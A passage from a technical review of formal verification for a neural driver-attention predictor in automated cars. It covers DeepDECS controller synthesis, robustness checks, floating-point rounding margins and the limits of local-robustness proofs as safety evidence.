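2. **Analyse.** A simple model combines DeepTake's three predictions with the car's speed and rates the driver as attentive, semi-attentive or inattentive. A driver who is not expected to respond at all counts as inattentive.
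3. **Plan.** A conventional controller picks a combination of alerts and a speed. It runs whenever the rating changes, and also on a timer while the driver is less than fully attentive, so that it can try something else if the first alert fails.
4. **Execute.** The car issues the alerts, which can be visual, acoustic or haptic (felt as a vibration, for example), and adjusts its speed.

The software applies the conservative rule in the second step. If the current sensor data lie outside the regions that the verifier found robust, it lowers the driver's rating, for example from attentive to semi-attentive. This need not take much computing in the car. The software could store the centre and verified radius of each region and measure the current reading's distance from each centre. With 10,000 regions and 21 features, that is a few hundred thousand simple operations.

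Because the rule can only lower a rating, its mistakes cause needless alerts but never make an inattentive driver look attentive. However, it leaves the rating unchanged in any region where the network is consistently wrong, and it may trigger very often. The clustering of the takeover data left 5,917 points in regions of their own, so a driver whose readings resemble those points might rarely be inside a region of any useful size. Frequent alerts cause stress and annoyance.

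This rule was still under development when Calinescu and colleagues described the loop in 2021. The later version of the controller runs its checks on each reading as it arrives instead of looking up stored regions.

### Why an imperfect predictor can be enough

DeepTake misclassifies takeover time in about 7% of test cases. Calinescu and colleagues consider this accurate enough because they designed Safe-SCAD for cars that can keep themselves safe at all times, if necessary with a minimum-risk manoeuvre. If DeepTake wrongly rates a driver as attentive, the driver may miss an alert and fail to take over, but the car can still stop by itself.

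This argument makes safety depend mostly on the manoeuvre rather than the predictor. The manoeuvre also carries risk, since it can leave a car stopped in a motorway lane, and the 2021 model assigns it a risk greater than zero. A UK government consultation proposed giving an inattentive driver 15 seconds to recover before the car begins the manoeuvre. A good predictor would make such stops rarer by getting the driver's attention back earlier.

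How much safety the verified regions add therefore depends on how dependable the manoeuvre is. If it is dependable enough for the argument to hold, the regions mainly spare drivers some stops and alerts. The regions matter more to safety if the manoeuvre is less dependable, but it is then unclear whether 93% accuracy is enough.

The argument also works only at Level 3 and above, because at Level 2 the human is still driving and the system cannot rely on a manoeuvre of this kind. Calinescu and colleagues left Level 2 for future work. That gap matters more now that BMW, for one, is concentrating on enhanced Level 2 systems.

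### The first controller and its blind spot

An automated search produced the 2021 controller. With two alerts that can each be on or off and two speed levels, the controller has eight possible actions. It must choose one in each of 16 situations (two levels of reduced attention times eight combinations of current alerts and speed). That gives 8¹⁶, or about 280 trillion, possible controllers.

A program called EvoChecker searched them with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the best candidates found so far. For each candidate, a probabilistic model checker calculated the expected nuisance, risk and progress over a four-hour drive. It computed these averages from the model's equations, whereas a simulation would estimate them from random runs. The search took 99 seconds on a small desktop computer.

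But the model treated the driver's rating as the driver's true state. A controller that is optimal under this assumption may perform poorly when the network is wrong. DeepDECS (Deep-learning aware Discrete-Event Controller Synthesis), a method Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues published in 2024, removes the assumption by including the network's errors in the model.

### Two checks on each prediction

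DeepDECS first tests whether the network's prediction for each input passes one or more checks. Calinescu and colleagues call all such checks "verification techniques", but only one of the two they use is formal verification.

The first is a confidence threshold. Softmax converts the network's scores into probabilities, and the largest probability can serve as a measure of confidence. Networks are often overconfident, so temperature scaling first divides all the scores by one constant. Engineers choose this constant on held-out data so that predictions made with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. For example, scores of 3, 1 and 0 give the top class a confidence of 84%. If the constant is 2, the scores become 1.5, 0.5 and 0, and the confidence drops to 63%. The prediction is the same, but its confidence is now below the 80% threshold that DeepDECS uses.

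This check covers one output for one input and proves nothing about any other. A network can assign 99% confidence to its answer for one input and give a different answer for an almost identical input.

The second check is a proof of local robustness, which uses a method called GloRo Nets. The method computes a limit K on how fast the lead of the top class over any other class can shrink as the input moves. If

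lead > K · ε,

no input within distance ε can have a different class. Calinescu and colleagues use straight-line distance and an ε of 0.05. If K were 4, a lead of 0.3 would pass, because the lead can shrink by at most 0.2 within that distance. A lead of 0.1 would fail, although the network might well be robust there, since K has to hold everywhere and the network may change much more slowly near this input. The check is sound but incomplete.

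### From test results to a Markov chain

The next step is to measure how often the network is right when the checks pass and when they fail. DeepDECS splits the test data by check result and builds a confusion matrix for each part, which is a table that counts how often inputs of each true class receive each prediction. Let C_v[k, k′] be the number of test inputs with check result v, true class k and predicted class k′. The probability that an input of true class k gets prediction k′ and check result v is then

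p(k, k′, v) = C_v[k, k′] / (number of test inputs whose true class is k).

Here is an invented example with one check and two classes instead of three.

| True state | Passed, predicted attentive | Passed, predicted inattentive | Failed, predicted attentive | Failed, predicted inattentive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive | 720 | 30 | 150 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Inattentive | 10 | 290 | 80 | 120 | 500 |

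For an inattentive driver, the four probabilities are 10/500 = 0.02, 0.58, 0.16 and 0.24, which add up to one. The denominator is the number of cases in the whole row. The DeepDECS paper's general formula correctly uses this denominator, but a worked example in the paper divides by only the cases in the row that share the same check result. Here, that would give 10/300 for the first probability and make the row add up to two.

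With the invented numbers, a controller that ignores the check and alerts the driver whenever the network predicts "inattentive" misses 18% of inattentive drivers and disturbs 13% of attentive ones. A more cautious controller, which stays silent only if the network predicts "attentive" and the check passes, misses 2% of inattentive drivers but disturbs 28% of attentive ones.

DeepDECS then puts these probabilities into a Markov chain, a model that moves between states with probabilities that depend only on the current state. An engineer first writes the chain as if the controller had access to the driver's true state. A software tool expands it so that each state also records the network's prediction and the check results. At each update of the driver's state, the tool multiplies the original probability by the matching p. If a driver becomes inattentive with probability 0.05 in one step,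 the chance that this happens while the network predicts "attentive" and the check passes is 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001. The controller may base its choice on the prediction and the check results, but not on the true state.

Because this model doesn't include the network's weights, the method works for networks far too large for closed-loop verification, but its results can only be about probabilities.

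It also makes the strong assumption that each new prediction depends on the driver's true state at that moment, and not on whether the previous prediction was wrong. With the invented numbers, the chance of three misses in a row for a driver who stays inattentive is 0.02³, or eight in a million. But real errors probably cluster, because a network that misclassifies a driver with an unusual pulse or way of looking at the road is likely to misclassify the same driver a second later. In the extreme case, the same 2% of drivers are always misclassified, and the chance of three misses in a row is still 2%. The model could therefore greatly underestimate the risk of a long lapse.

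This view still requires a plant model. The chain must include the probabilities with which drivers lose and regain attention under each combination of alerts. Calinescu and colleagues say these are much harder to determine than the controller's timing, and they found little data on how long drivers take to become inattentive. They suggest using existing studies, controlled experiments and recordings from cars on the road, possibly with a separate model for each driver. Estimating these probabilities is less demanding than finding an exact equation for the driver, but a controller built on wrong estimates can still be unsafe.

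### Searching for a controller that trades risk against nuisance

In the driver system, the controller chooses among eight combinations of visual, acoustic and haptic alerts. DeepDECS looks for controllers that keep total risk and total nuisance low over a 45-minute trip, with upper limits of 100 for risk and 6,000 for nuisance. The modellers assign the risk and nuisance scores to states, so the limits have no meaning outside the model.

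Fewer alerts usually mean more risk, so there is rarely a single best controller. The search returns a set of Pareto-optimal controllers, meaning that no other controller is better on one measure without being worse on the other. Someone still has to choose one of them. There were too many combinations to try them all, so EvoChecker searched for a close approximation of this set, using five processors for five hours.

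Before spending time on improving the network, an engineer can also solve the problem for a hypothetical network that is always right, to check whether the takeover system requires too much of its drivers. Calinescu and colleagues prove that a controller with perfect predictions can achieve any result that is possible with an imperfect network. If no controller meets the limits with perfect predictions, a better network won't help, and the designer has to change the alerts, the car or the limits.

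The final guarantee is that the *expected* risk and nuisance stay within their limits in the model. These are averages over many trips, so a controller can meet the limits and still produce a few very dangerous trips. An ordinary robustness proof, by contrast, holds for every input in the region it covers.

The guarantee also requires test data that represent the operational design domain, and simulator data may not. The probabilities would be exact only with an infinitely large test set. In the invented example, 10 misses in 500 cases are compatible with a true rate from about 1% to 4%, but the Markov chain treats 2% as exact. However, because each count is divided by the total for its true class, the mix of attentive and inattentive drivers in the test data need not match the mix on the road.

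Two later works try to deal with changing conditions. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) also builds a Markov chain from test data, but estimates the network's errors separately for each environment condition. *Online Controller Synthesis for Robot Collision Avoidance* (2025) extends DeepDECS with a system that measures the errors of an updated network and synthesises a new controller from them. Doing this for drivers would be awkward, because the car can measure a driver's true takeover time only when it issues a takeover request.

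### How much the checks contributed

DeepDECS, which models the driver network's errors, found controllers that met both limits. Calinescu and colleagues also synthesised controllers on the assumption that the network is always right, and none of these met both limits.

The benefit of formal verification is much less clear. On the driver system, the confidence threshold led to much better controllers than the robustness proof. Using both was only marginally better than using the threshold alone, and their plotted results look almost identical. This small gain requires much more computation. The threshold takes 0.2 milliseconds per prediction on a laptop, while both checks together take about 110, which is still fast enough for a driver-monitoring system.

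The robustness proof did better in a second case study, where a mobile robot must decide at each waypoint whether to proceed or wait for another moving object to pass. There it led to slightly better controllers than the confidence threshold did, and combining the two produced better controllers still. A different ε or a tighter verifier might help on the driver data, where slightly fewer than half the test inputs passed the robustness check.

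The robot's test counts for the confidence threshold show that even a useful check can be least effective when it is most needed.

| True situation | Passed: right | Passed: wrong | Failed: right | Failed: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On a collision course | 2,302 | 180 | 2,786 | 353 |
| Not on a collision course | 25,095 | 1,266 | 8,571 | 8,447 |

The network was right for 95% of the inputs that passed the check and 56% of those that failed, but most of this difference comes from the second row. When the robot was on a collision course, the network was right 93% of the time if the check passed and 89% if it failed. Of the 533 collision courses that the network missed, 180, or about a third, had passed the check. A controller that acted on every prediction that passed the check would drive on in all 180 cases.

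Calinescu and colleagues also prove that adding another check can never make the best available controller worse, because the search can still select a controller that doesn't use the new result. Even a check that is reliably wrong is useful, because its results can be reversed. The theorem assumes that the probabilities are known. In practice they are estimated from test data, and each new check can split that data into twice as many parts, which leaves less data for each estimate and makes the estimates less certain.

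The theorem also bears on the role of proof in DeepDECS, which treats a sound robustness proof and a rule of thumb alike as signals and uses test data to estimate how much each is worth. A verifier that occasionally reported a false proof would do little harm if its answers still correlated with correct predictions. Soundness matters when people rely on the proof itself, as in the collision-avoidance work, but DeepDECS relies on how often the network was right when the verifier reported a proof. Supporters of formal verification can fairly cite DeepDECS as a way to use their results in a larger system, but the driver study is weak evidence that such a system needs formal proofs.

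### What a test with drivers would need

Calinescu and colleagues calculated the risk and nuisance in the DeepDECS driver results from the Markov chain, rather than measuring them with people responding to the system's alerts. The data on the network's errors came from the earlier simulator study behind DeepTake. In 2021, Calinescu and colleagues planned to evaluate the complete system in a driving simulator.

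Such a study can show whether the alerts help, but it tests the predictor only if some drivers are slow. DeepTake's fastest class includes every takeover under 2.6 seconds. If all participants respond faster than that, a program that always predicts "fast" would do just as well. A demanding test would need drivers absorbed in another task, or drowsy enough that some take more than six seconds.

### What regulators and standards ask for

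According to Calinescu and colleagues, the UN regulation on automated lane keeping, which inspired the Safe-SCAD design, requires the car to be able to tell whether the driver is in the seat, belted and attentive. The regulation suggests signs of attentiveness such as blinking, eye closure and deliberate head or body movements, but manufacturers may choose their own methods. It also recommends visual, acoustic and haptic warnings without prescribing how to use them. A network like DeepTake could therefore be one way to meet the requirement, whether or not its robustness has been proved.

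Verification is also fast enough to use in the car under the regulatory time limits. The car must establish that a driver is unavailable within 30 seconds of the driver losing concentration, which is more than 270 times as long as the two DeepDECS checks take.

Formal methods had a small role in the relevant safety standard, ISO/PAS 21448, when the project began. The standard covers safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which concerns hazards that arise when a system works as designed but its design or sensors are inadequate for the situation. A takeover predictor that misjudges a driver is one such hazard. Calinescu and colleagues describe the verification approach in the 2019 edition as purely testing-based and present their exhaustive model checking as an improvement on it. ISO has since replaced that edition with a full standard and published a separate document on AI in road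 vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800, so the comparison applies to the rules as they stood in 2021.

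## Does the proof hold for the software that runs?

Most proofs about neural networks assume exact real-number arithmetic, but onboard computers round the result of almost every operation, so the function they compute differs slightly from the one in the proof. The difference matters most for proofs about the network alone, because such a proof is valuable only if it covers every input. In a closed-loop proof, rounding can count as one more small disturbance. Rounding is hardly a concern for DeepDECS, because its error rates come from running the network on test data and so already include the effects of rounding.

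### Rounding and the order of operations

Computers usually store such numbers in floating point, a binary version of scientific notation. Single precision, the default in most machine-learning software, keeps 24 binary digits of each number, and double precision keeps 53. With 24 digits, a computer can store every whole number up to 2²⁴, or 16,777,216, but not the next one. The sum

(2²⁴ + 1) − 2²⁴

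therefore gives 1 in double precision and 0 in single precision, where 2²⁴ + 1 rounds back to 2²⁴ before the subtraction. The order matters too: (2²⁴ − 2²⁴) + 1 gives 1 in both formats.

Each hidden unit in DeepTake's first layer computes a longer sum of the same kind, adding 21 products and a bias. There are about 10²⁵ ways to add 22 numbers two at a time, and software libraries use an order chosen for speed. On some hardware the order can change from one run to the next, so a network may give slightly different scores for identical data.

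ReLU itself adds no rounding error, because max(0, z) returns either 0 or z unchanged. Rounding can change how other activation functions behave. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of SoftSign, x/(1 + |x|), which never decreases as x rises in exact arithmetic. In single precision, it falls from 0.9375 to about 0.93749994 when x rises from 15 to about 15.000003.

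### Ideal and deployed soundness

Let f be the ideal network and f̂ the program that runs. A verifier is sound for the ideal network if its proofs guarantee that f(x) lies in Y for every x in X. It is sound for the deployed network if its proofs guarantee that f̂(x) lies in Y for every x in X that the computer can represent, whatever precision and order of operations the program uses. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity argued in 2025 that the first guarantee does not imply the second.

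The sum above shows why. Careful verifiers round their lower limits down and their upper limits up, so that the limits contain the exact result. In double precision, this correctly gives limits of 1 and 1 for the sum, but the deployed program, in single precision, outputs 0. Switching the verifier to single precision is not enough, because it still gets exactly 1 if it subtracts first. If it adds in the same order as the program, its limits become 0 and 2, which include the program's answer. But a verifier cannot try 10²⁵ orders for each unit, so it needs either a fixed order or a bound that holds for every order.

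Every verifier that Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity tested gave wrong results on networks built to exploit the gap between real arithmetic and floating-point execution. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, lists α,β-CROWN, Marabou, NeuralSAT, nnenum, CORA and NNV among the tools that assume real arithmetic. The Safe-SCAD team used Marabou, so the regions they verified for the takeover predictor are proven only for the network as computed in real arithmetic.

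### How much honest rounding matters

The evidence is more reassuring for ordinarily trained networks, which are not designed to mislead a verifier. Murray examined a certifier that uses the same inequality as the robustness check in DeepDECS, lead > K · ε. The certifier works in exact fractions and has a formal proof of correctness, but Murray still found 30 false certificates for each of three image classifiers running in single precision.

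All the counterexamples involved tiny distances, with ε between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. At the distances people normally use for these classifiers, 0.141 to 0.3, a search from every certified test image found no counterexample. The search could have missed some, but probably few, because most images pass the check by a margin much larger than the rounding errors.

Manino and colleagues provide similar evidence for control networks. They translated VNN-COMP problems into C code and reran the counterexamples that ordinary verifiers had found. For 206 of 208 false properties, at least one counterexample still violated the property in the C code. Those 206 include all 193 false properties from three control tasks (balancing a pole, joining an aircraft formation and docking a spacecraft). This suggests that few verdicts on trained controllers depend on rounding, although the study tested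 only refutations, not proofs.

### Adding a margin for rounding

Murray's remedy is to bound the rounding error and require a lead large enough to absorb it. In single precision, each operation changes its result by a factor between 1 − u and 1 + u, where u = 2⁻²⁴, or about 0.00000006. The method follows the worst possible error through the network one layer at a time. At each layer, it multiplies the error so far by the most that the layer can stretch its input, then adds the layer's own rounding error. The bound holds for any order of addition. The new check is

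lead > K · ε + E₁ + E₂,

where E₁ bounds the error in the lead at the tested input and E₂ bounds it at any other input within ε.

Murray tried this on networks with five to twelve hidden layers, most of them 128 to 1,024 units wide. The table shows the share of test inputs that each check certified in single precision. "Measured" means that Murray also ran the network in double precision, which gives a tighter bound.

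| Task | Inputs | Ignoring rounding | With rounding | With rounding, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 784 | 95.7% | 95.5% | 95.7% |
| Particle physics (HIGGS, width 1,024) | 28 | 82.9% | 76.8% | 81.6% |
| Colour photographs (CIFAR-10) | 3,072 | 46.1% | 18.9% | 33.0% |

The physics task is the closest to DeepTake, because it has 28 features on a standardised scale. With layers only 128 units wide, the loss was 0.42 percentage points. Each check takes milliseconds on a laptop. Rounding caused no loss in double precision, but in half precision, which keeps only 11 binary digits, the method could not certify any inputs.

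Another method, used by the tool FMIPVerify, puts the rounding into the mixed-integer encoding itself. Each unit's total then becomes a narrow range instead of a single value, and the optimiser searches these ranges for a counterexample. According to Murray, FMIPVerify's developers tested it on images of only 7 by 7 pixels, with networks about a tenth the size of Murray's networks, the smallest of which has 216,000 parameters. DeepTake is smaller still, so size alone should not rule this method out.

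### An error bound for a network of DeepTake's size

For a small network, a rough version of this calculation fits on a page. In a unit with n inputs, each product goes through one multiplication and at most n additions, so it undergoes at most n + 1 roundings. From DeepTake's inputs to one of its scores, that makes at most

(21 + 1) + (23 + 1) + (14 + 1) + (8 + 1) = 70

roundings. ReLU adds none and never enlarges an error. Let M be the score that the network would produce if one replaced every weight, bias and input with its absolute value. Then

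error in a score ≤ ((1 + u)⁷⁰ − 1) · M ≈ 0.0000042 · M,

whatever the order of addition, provided that no number becomes too large or too small for the format.

M depends on the trained weights. For example, if no input exceeds 3 in absolute value, the absolute values of each unit's weights add up to 5, and the biases are negligible, then M is 3 × 5⁴ = 1,875. Each score is then off by at most 0.008, and one class's lead over another by at most 0.016.

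If the third class has negligible probability, softmax turns a lead of 0.016 into probabilities of about 50.4% and 49.6%. Probabilities of 80% and 20% would require a lead of 1.39, nearly ninety times as large. On these assumptions, ordinary rounding could change DeepTake's answer only for drivers for whom the network rates two classes almost equally likely.

An engineer can include the margin by changing the property from f_c(x) > f_j(x) to

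f_c(x) > f_j(x) + 0.016

and running the verifier again. The condition is still linear, so the problem should not become much harder. For a whole region, M has to use the largest absolute value of each input in that region. The result then covers every order of addition, and the car's software does not need to use any particular one. Fixing the order is still worthwhile on a dedicated processor, because it makes the program's answers repeatable.

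The margin depends heavily on the floating-point format. It would be about 0.00000000003 in double precision and about 130 in half precision. No useful property would hold with a margin as large as 130.

This simple bound also gets looser quickly as depth increases. An ACAS Xu network has six hidden layers of 50 units, which gives up to 312 roundings in computing a score. Under the same assumptions about weights and inputs, M would be 3 × 5⁷, or about 234,000, and the margin would be 8.7. Most of that margin arises because the bound assumes every unit takes its largest conceivable value at once. A verifier has already computed much tighter limits on each unit, so an engineer could use those in place of M.

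### Verifying the program itself

The most direct way to address the gap is to verify the C code that the car will run. Software verifiers model the program's 32-bit arithmetic, including how each operation rounds. ESBMC, for example, runs the program on symbols instead of numbers, then passes the resulting formulas to a logic solver.

Manino and colleagues tested eight such tools on 912 small C programs, each with a stated property already known to be true or false. The property is true in 450 of them. The programs range from single functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. Each tool had 15 minutes of processor time per program. The table shows the six tools that solved the most programs.

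| Tool | Correct proofs | False proofs | Correct refutations | False refutations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 66 | 0 | 305 | 121 |
| ESBMC | 76 | 0 | 86 | 0 |
| Pinaka | 44 | 0 | 71 | 82 |
| PeSCo | 24 | 10 | 25 | 0 |
| CPAChecker | 18 | 0 | 19 | 0 |
| UAutomizer | 9 | 0 | 27 | 12 |

ESBMC, the best tool for proofs, proved only about one in six of the true properties. All ten of PeSCo's false proofs were about complete ReLU networks that encode true-or-false logic puzzles. CBMC solved 80 of the 296 problems about controllers with two hidden layers of 64 to 256 units, and the other seven tools solved none. DeepTake's layers are narrower than those controllers' layers, but most of the networks that ESBMC solved in one test category had layers only four units wide.

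Progress has also been uneven. The 2024 version of ESBMC solved 162 of the programs with no errors, the 2025 version solved 231 but got ten wrong, and the 2026 version solved 114 with no errors.

The tools did much better on single-layer programs. Of 86 such programs, ESBMC answered 72 correctly, while CBMC answered 69 correctly and seven incorrectly. At present, it may be most practical to use software verifiers to check each layer's code for programming errors, and an ordinary network verifier with a rounding margin to check the claim about the whole network.

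If the software rounds its inputs to a coarse enough grid, as in Bak and Tran's study of ACAS Xu, a manufacturer could test the network on every possible input using the actual processor, and the results would include every rounding error. DeepTake has too many input features for this approach.

### Fixed-point networks

Small processors often handle whole numbers much more efficiently than floating point. In fixed-point arithmetic, the program stores every value as a whole number with the binary point in a fixed position. Rounding a value to 27 binary digits after the point changes it by at most 2⁻²⁷. Adding two values in the same format is exact, so the order of addition no longer matters, as long as the final result fits the format.

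The designer has to decide how many digits each operation needs. *Sound Mixed Fixed-Point Quantization of Neural Networks* (Lohar, Jeangoudoux et al., 2023) presents a tool called Aster that automates this choice. Aster first bounds every value in the network to make sure that none overflows. It then uses mixed-integer programming to find an efficient set of digit counts that keeps the total error below a given limit for all permitted inputs.

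In tests on 18 neural controllers with 60 to 44,545 parameters (weights and biases), Aster succeeded on 15 with an error limit of 0.001 and on 14 with a limit of 0.00001. The 15 included a cruise controller with 980 parameters, about as many as DeepTake has. For a car-steering network with 500 hidden units, Aster took less than 50 seconds, and the resulting circuit needs only 27 clock cycles per decision.

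In the three failures, Aster's loose bounds on intermediate values reached about a billion. One failure involved a VerticalCAS network, which worked when one input was limited to between −130 and −129 instead of between −133 and −129, so the obstacle seems to be the size of the input region more than the network.

Given Aster's guarantee, if a verifier shows that the ideal controller meets its specification by a margin of 0.001, the fixed-point code meets it too. Lohar and colleagues note that closed-loop methods can typically allow for a bounded error of this kind.

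Other tools directly verify the whole-number version of the network instead of the ideal one. *An MILP Encoding for Efficient Verification of Quantized Deep Neural Networks* (Mistry, Saha and Biswas) encodes its exact bit-level behaviour as a mixed-integer problem. *Towards Efficient Verification of Quantized Neural Networks* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) adds gradient-based search and bound propagation, which make it possible to verify larger perception networks than earlier methods could handle.

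### Errors in the verifier's own arithmetic

A verifier also rounds its calculations, so its verdict can be wrong even for the ideal network. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, found inputs that prove two verifiers unsound. Tsao and Talbot, in *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*, describe a significant gap between what verifiers guarantee in theory and what their implementations deliver. Commercial optimisers contribute to this gap. Lohar and colleagues found that the popular optimisers CPLEX and Gurobi allow tolerances no lower than about 10⁻⁶. This was too coarse for their purposes, so they used SCIP, which allowed a tolerance of 10⁻¹⁵.

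A separate program that checks the verifier's proof removes this problem. If the checker uses exact fractions, no rounding can affect its verdict.

But the proof is still about f, not f̂. The certifier that Murray examined used exact fractions and was formally proved correct, yet its certificates failed when the network ran in single precision. The property therefore has to include the rounding margin before the verifier starts. In the earlier example with two hidden units, the verifier has to prove that y stays below 2.25 − E, where E bounds the program's error.

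### Deliberate tampering

The case for small margins assumes that nobody has tried to make the rounding errors large. Murray did try, by changing the biases of the three image classifiers but not their weights. The digit classifier's accuracy fell from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier that ignores rounding still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images. For 24 of these, Murray found a nearby image that the network classified differently. For the other two classifiers, the numbers were 204 and 370, or 2.5% and 7.9% of the certified images.

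The rounding bound exposes these alterations because it grows with the numbers inside the network, and Murray's own method certified nothing on the altered networks. An accuracy test or a proof about the ideal network would have missed them. An engineer who calculates M for a takeover predictor and gets 10 billion instead of a few thousand should check where the network came from.

Someone could also change the weights after verification. *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (2025) presents BFAVerifier, which checks whether a property of a fixed-point network still holds when individual bits of its stored weights change. It first computes bounds that cover all the allowed changes, and if these are too loose to prove the property, it solves an exact mixed-integer problem. For most products, a digital signature on the weights would be simpler, although it would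 not protect against memory faults after the program has loaded them.

### What would settle the question for a given product

For a network with tens or hundreds of units on a known processor, floating-point rounding looks like a solvable engineering problem. The manufacturer would have to extract the weights from the finished software, state the number format, calculate the worst rounding error over each verified region, and repeat the proofs with that error as a margin. An independent checker could then confirm the proofs in exact arithmetic. Rounding cannot invalidate the properties that still hold. If some fail, the manufacturer can tighten the error bound, switch to double precision, or accept that the affected regions are unverified.

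The manufacturer would also need to confirm that the processor and libraries round numbers as the calculation assumes. Murray found that TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, departs from the usual rules by replacing extremely small numbers with zero in single and double precision. The effect is minute, but the engineer has to know about it in order to enlarge the bound slightly to cover it.

Mistakes in the code around the network could do far more damage. Before DeepTake's network receives any data, other software filters the pulse signal and rescales the features, using one formula for the heart-rate measures and another for most of the rest. Pakdamanian and colleagues also replaced missing values with the feature's average. A verifier that analyses only the network doesn't check these steps. If a programmer applied the wrong formula to a feature, the network's input could be off by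 whole standard deviations, which no rounding margin would cover. Ordinary software testing can catch such mistakes by running the same raw recordings through the car's program and the original research code and comparing the scores.

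## Does the verified property amount to safety?

A rounding margin can make a proof hold for the car's software, but the proved property may still not be useful. For example, a network that labels every driver "fast" is locally robust at every input and for every δ, because its label never changes. A car that relied on this network would never give a slow driver extra time.

In *Verification of the learned model*, guidance for developers of autonomous vehicles, Khlaaf and Ryan doubt that local robustness can support a safety argument. They object that the regions are arbitrary and that nobody can list all the future inputs around which the network's output should stay the same. They find it unclear what claim a proof of local robustness would be evidence for.

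For a takeover predictor, the safety claim would have to be that the driver takes over safely. Each step from the proof to that claim needs a premise that the verifier cannot establish.

| From | To | Premise |
|---|---|---|
| The label is the same within δ | The label is correct within δ | The label at the centre is correct, and so is the same label for everyone else in the region |
| The label is correct within δ | Realistic changes in this driver's data do not cause an error | The region contains the changes that sensors and drivers produce |
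| No errors for this driver | No errors on the road | The inputs met in use fall inside verified regions |
| No errors on the road | The driver takes over safely | Takeover time matters to the outcome, and the car makes good use of the prediction |

### A stable label and a correct one

An engineer can check the label at the centre by comparing it with the recorded takeover time. The label-guided regions of Gopinath and colleagues include this check because their labels come from the data, not the network. A network that classifies every driver as "fast" would fail in every region of slow drivers. A proof over such a region is therefore better evidence than a robustness proof around an arbitrary input, where the network's own output is treated as correct.

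But the recorded label describes one takeover by one person. DeepTake's boundary between low and medium takeover times is 2.6 seconds, and *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a systematic review, reports that mean takeover times average 2.72 seconds across studies. Many drivers are therefore probably close to the boundary. A driver who needs 2.5 seconds on one occasion and 2.7 on the next changes class without any visible change in gaze or pulse. No single label is right both times, so a network proven to always give that driver the same label will sometimes be wrong.

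A verified robustness radius is only meaningful alongside the network's accuracy. Pakdamanian and colleagues report that DeepTake misclassified about 2% of high takeover times and 5% of low ones, and did worst on medium ones. If a verifier proves robustness around the input for one of those misclassified high times, it proves that the network makes the same error throughout a region of inputs. A developer who chose between networks by verified radius alone would also tend to favour those that respond least to their inputs.

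### One δ in physical units

The table converts a δ of 0.1 into physical units for seven of DeepTake's features. Only the heart-rate measure converts exactly. The others need standard deviations that Pakdamanian and colleagues do not list, so the table uses the published range divided by √12, which is the standard deviation if the values are spread evenly over that range.

| Feature | Published range | Change allowed by δ = 0.1 |
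|---|---|---|
| Heart-rate variability (RMSSD) | 25 to 43 ms | 1.8 ms |
| Pupil size | 0 to 7, presumably mm | 0.2 mm |
| Steering wheel angle | −180 to 114° | 8.5° |
| Throttle pedal angle | 15 to 21° | 0.17° |
| Distance to hazard | 98 to 131 m | 0.95 m |
| Speed | 0 to 89 km/h | 2.6 km/h |
| Number of skin-conductance peaks | 1 to 6 | 0.14 of a peak |

The same δ can be large for one feature and small for another. Driving into a tunnel can widen a pupil by far more than 0.2 mm, whereas 8.5 degrees of steering is a lot on a straight motorway. (The steering figure is probably too high, since drivers keep the wheel near the centre most of the time.) A better region would have a separate limit for each feature, based on repeated measurements with the actual sensors. Verifiers work as well on a box with unequal sides as on a cube, so most of the work would be in taking the measurements.

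Some features cannot change by small amounts. The number of skin-conductance peaks is always a whole number, and under the same assumption, a change of one peak requires a δ of about 0.7. If the network codes gender as 0 or 1, the two values are about two standard deviations apart. A region with a δ of 0.1 therefore contains only real drivers of the same gender with the same peak count, although the formula appears to let every feature vary. To cover both genders and all four secondary tasks, an engineer would need eight separate proofs.

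Features also move together. DeepTake's three heart-rate measures all come from the same heartbeats, so a loose smartwatch would disturb all three at once. Suppose two rescaled features each range from −1 to 1 but never differ by more than 0.1. The real data then lie in a strip of area 0.39 inside a square of area 4. Unless the engineer adds the condition that the two values stay within 0.1 of each other, like the fixed sum of the two lane distances, about 90% of the region being verified consists of inputs that no driver could produce.

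A small region also leaves out some likely changes. Pakdamanian and colleagues replace missing values with the feature's average, which is zero after rescaling. If the eye tracker loses a pupil that is two standard deviations wider than average, the input jumps from 2 to 0, a change twenty times as large as a δ of 0.1. An engineer could write a property for this failure that fixes pupil size at zero, lets the other features vary a little, and requires that the network not label a slow driver "fast".

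### How much of real driving the regions cover

Volume is a poor measure of coverage. With 21 features, halving the radius of a region divides its volume by 2²¹, or about two million. If every rescaled feature ranges from −2 to 2 and a verifier has proved 10,000 separate regions with a δ of 0.1, those regions together fill about 5 parts in 10²⁴ of the space. But nearly all of the space consists of feature combinations that no driver will ever produce, and the proofs don't need to cover those.

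A more useful measure is the share of inputs not used to train the network or draw the regions that fall inside a verified region. This share estimates how often the proofs will apply in use. It can still be low, because a reading must be within δ of the centre in all 21 features at once. If each feature independently has a 90% chance of being that close, a reading falls inside the region only 11% of the time. At 80% per feature, the figure drops below 1%.

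Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, report this kind of measure for networks that classify sentences. A typical task is to recognise every way of asking a chatbot whether it is human. They generate new variations of known sentences algorithmically and measure how well the verified regions capture them. Small balls around known sentences are easy to verify but contain few of the new ones, and enlarging the balls to contain more makes them harder to verify.

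Better-shaped regions eased the trade-off. Casadio and colleagues took a sentence, generated variations with the same meaning, and enclosed them all in a box, which they could rotate to fit more tightly. These boxes were easier to verify and captured more new sentences than balls of a fixed radius. For a takeover predictor, the equivalent would be a box around many readings from drivers in a similar state, rotated to follow the features that vary together. Its coverage could be measured the same way, by counting how many new driver readings fall inside it.

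Their work also shows that a region can include inputs that don't belong in it. A box meant for questions about whether the speaker is human might also contain a different question, such as "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?" The network would then provably misclassify that question. A region meant for fast drivers could also contain a slow one, so the held-out inputs should check the labels as well as the coverage.

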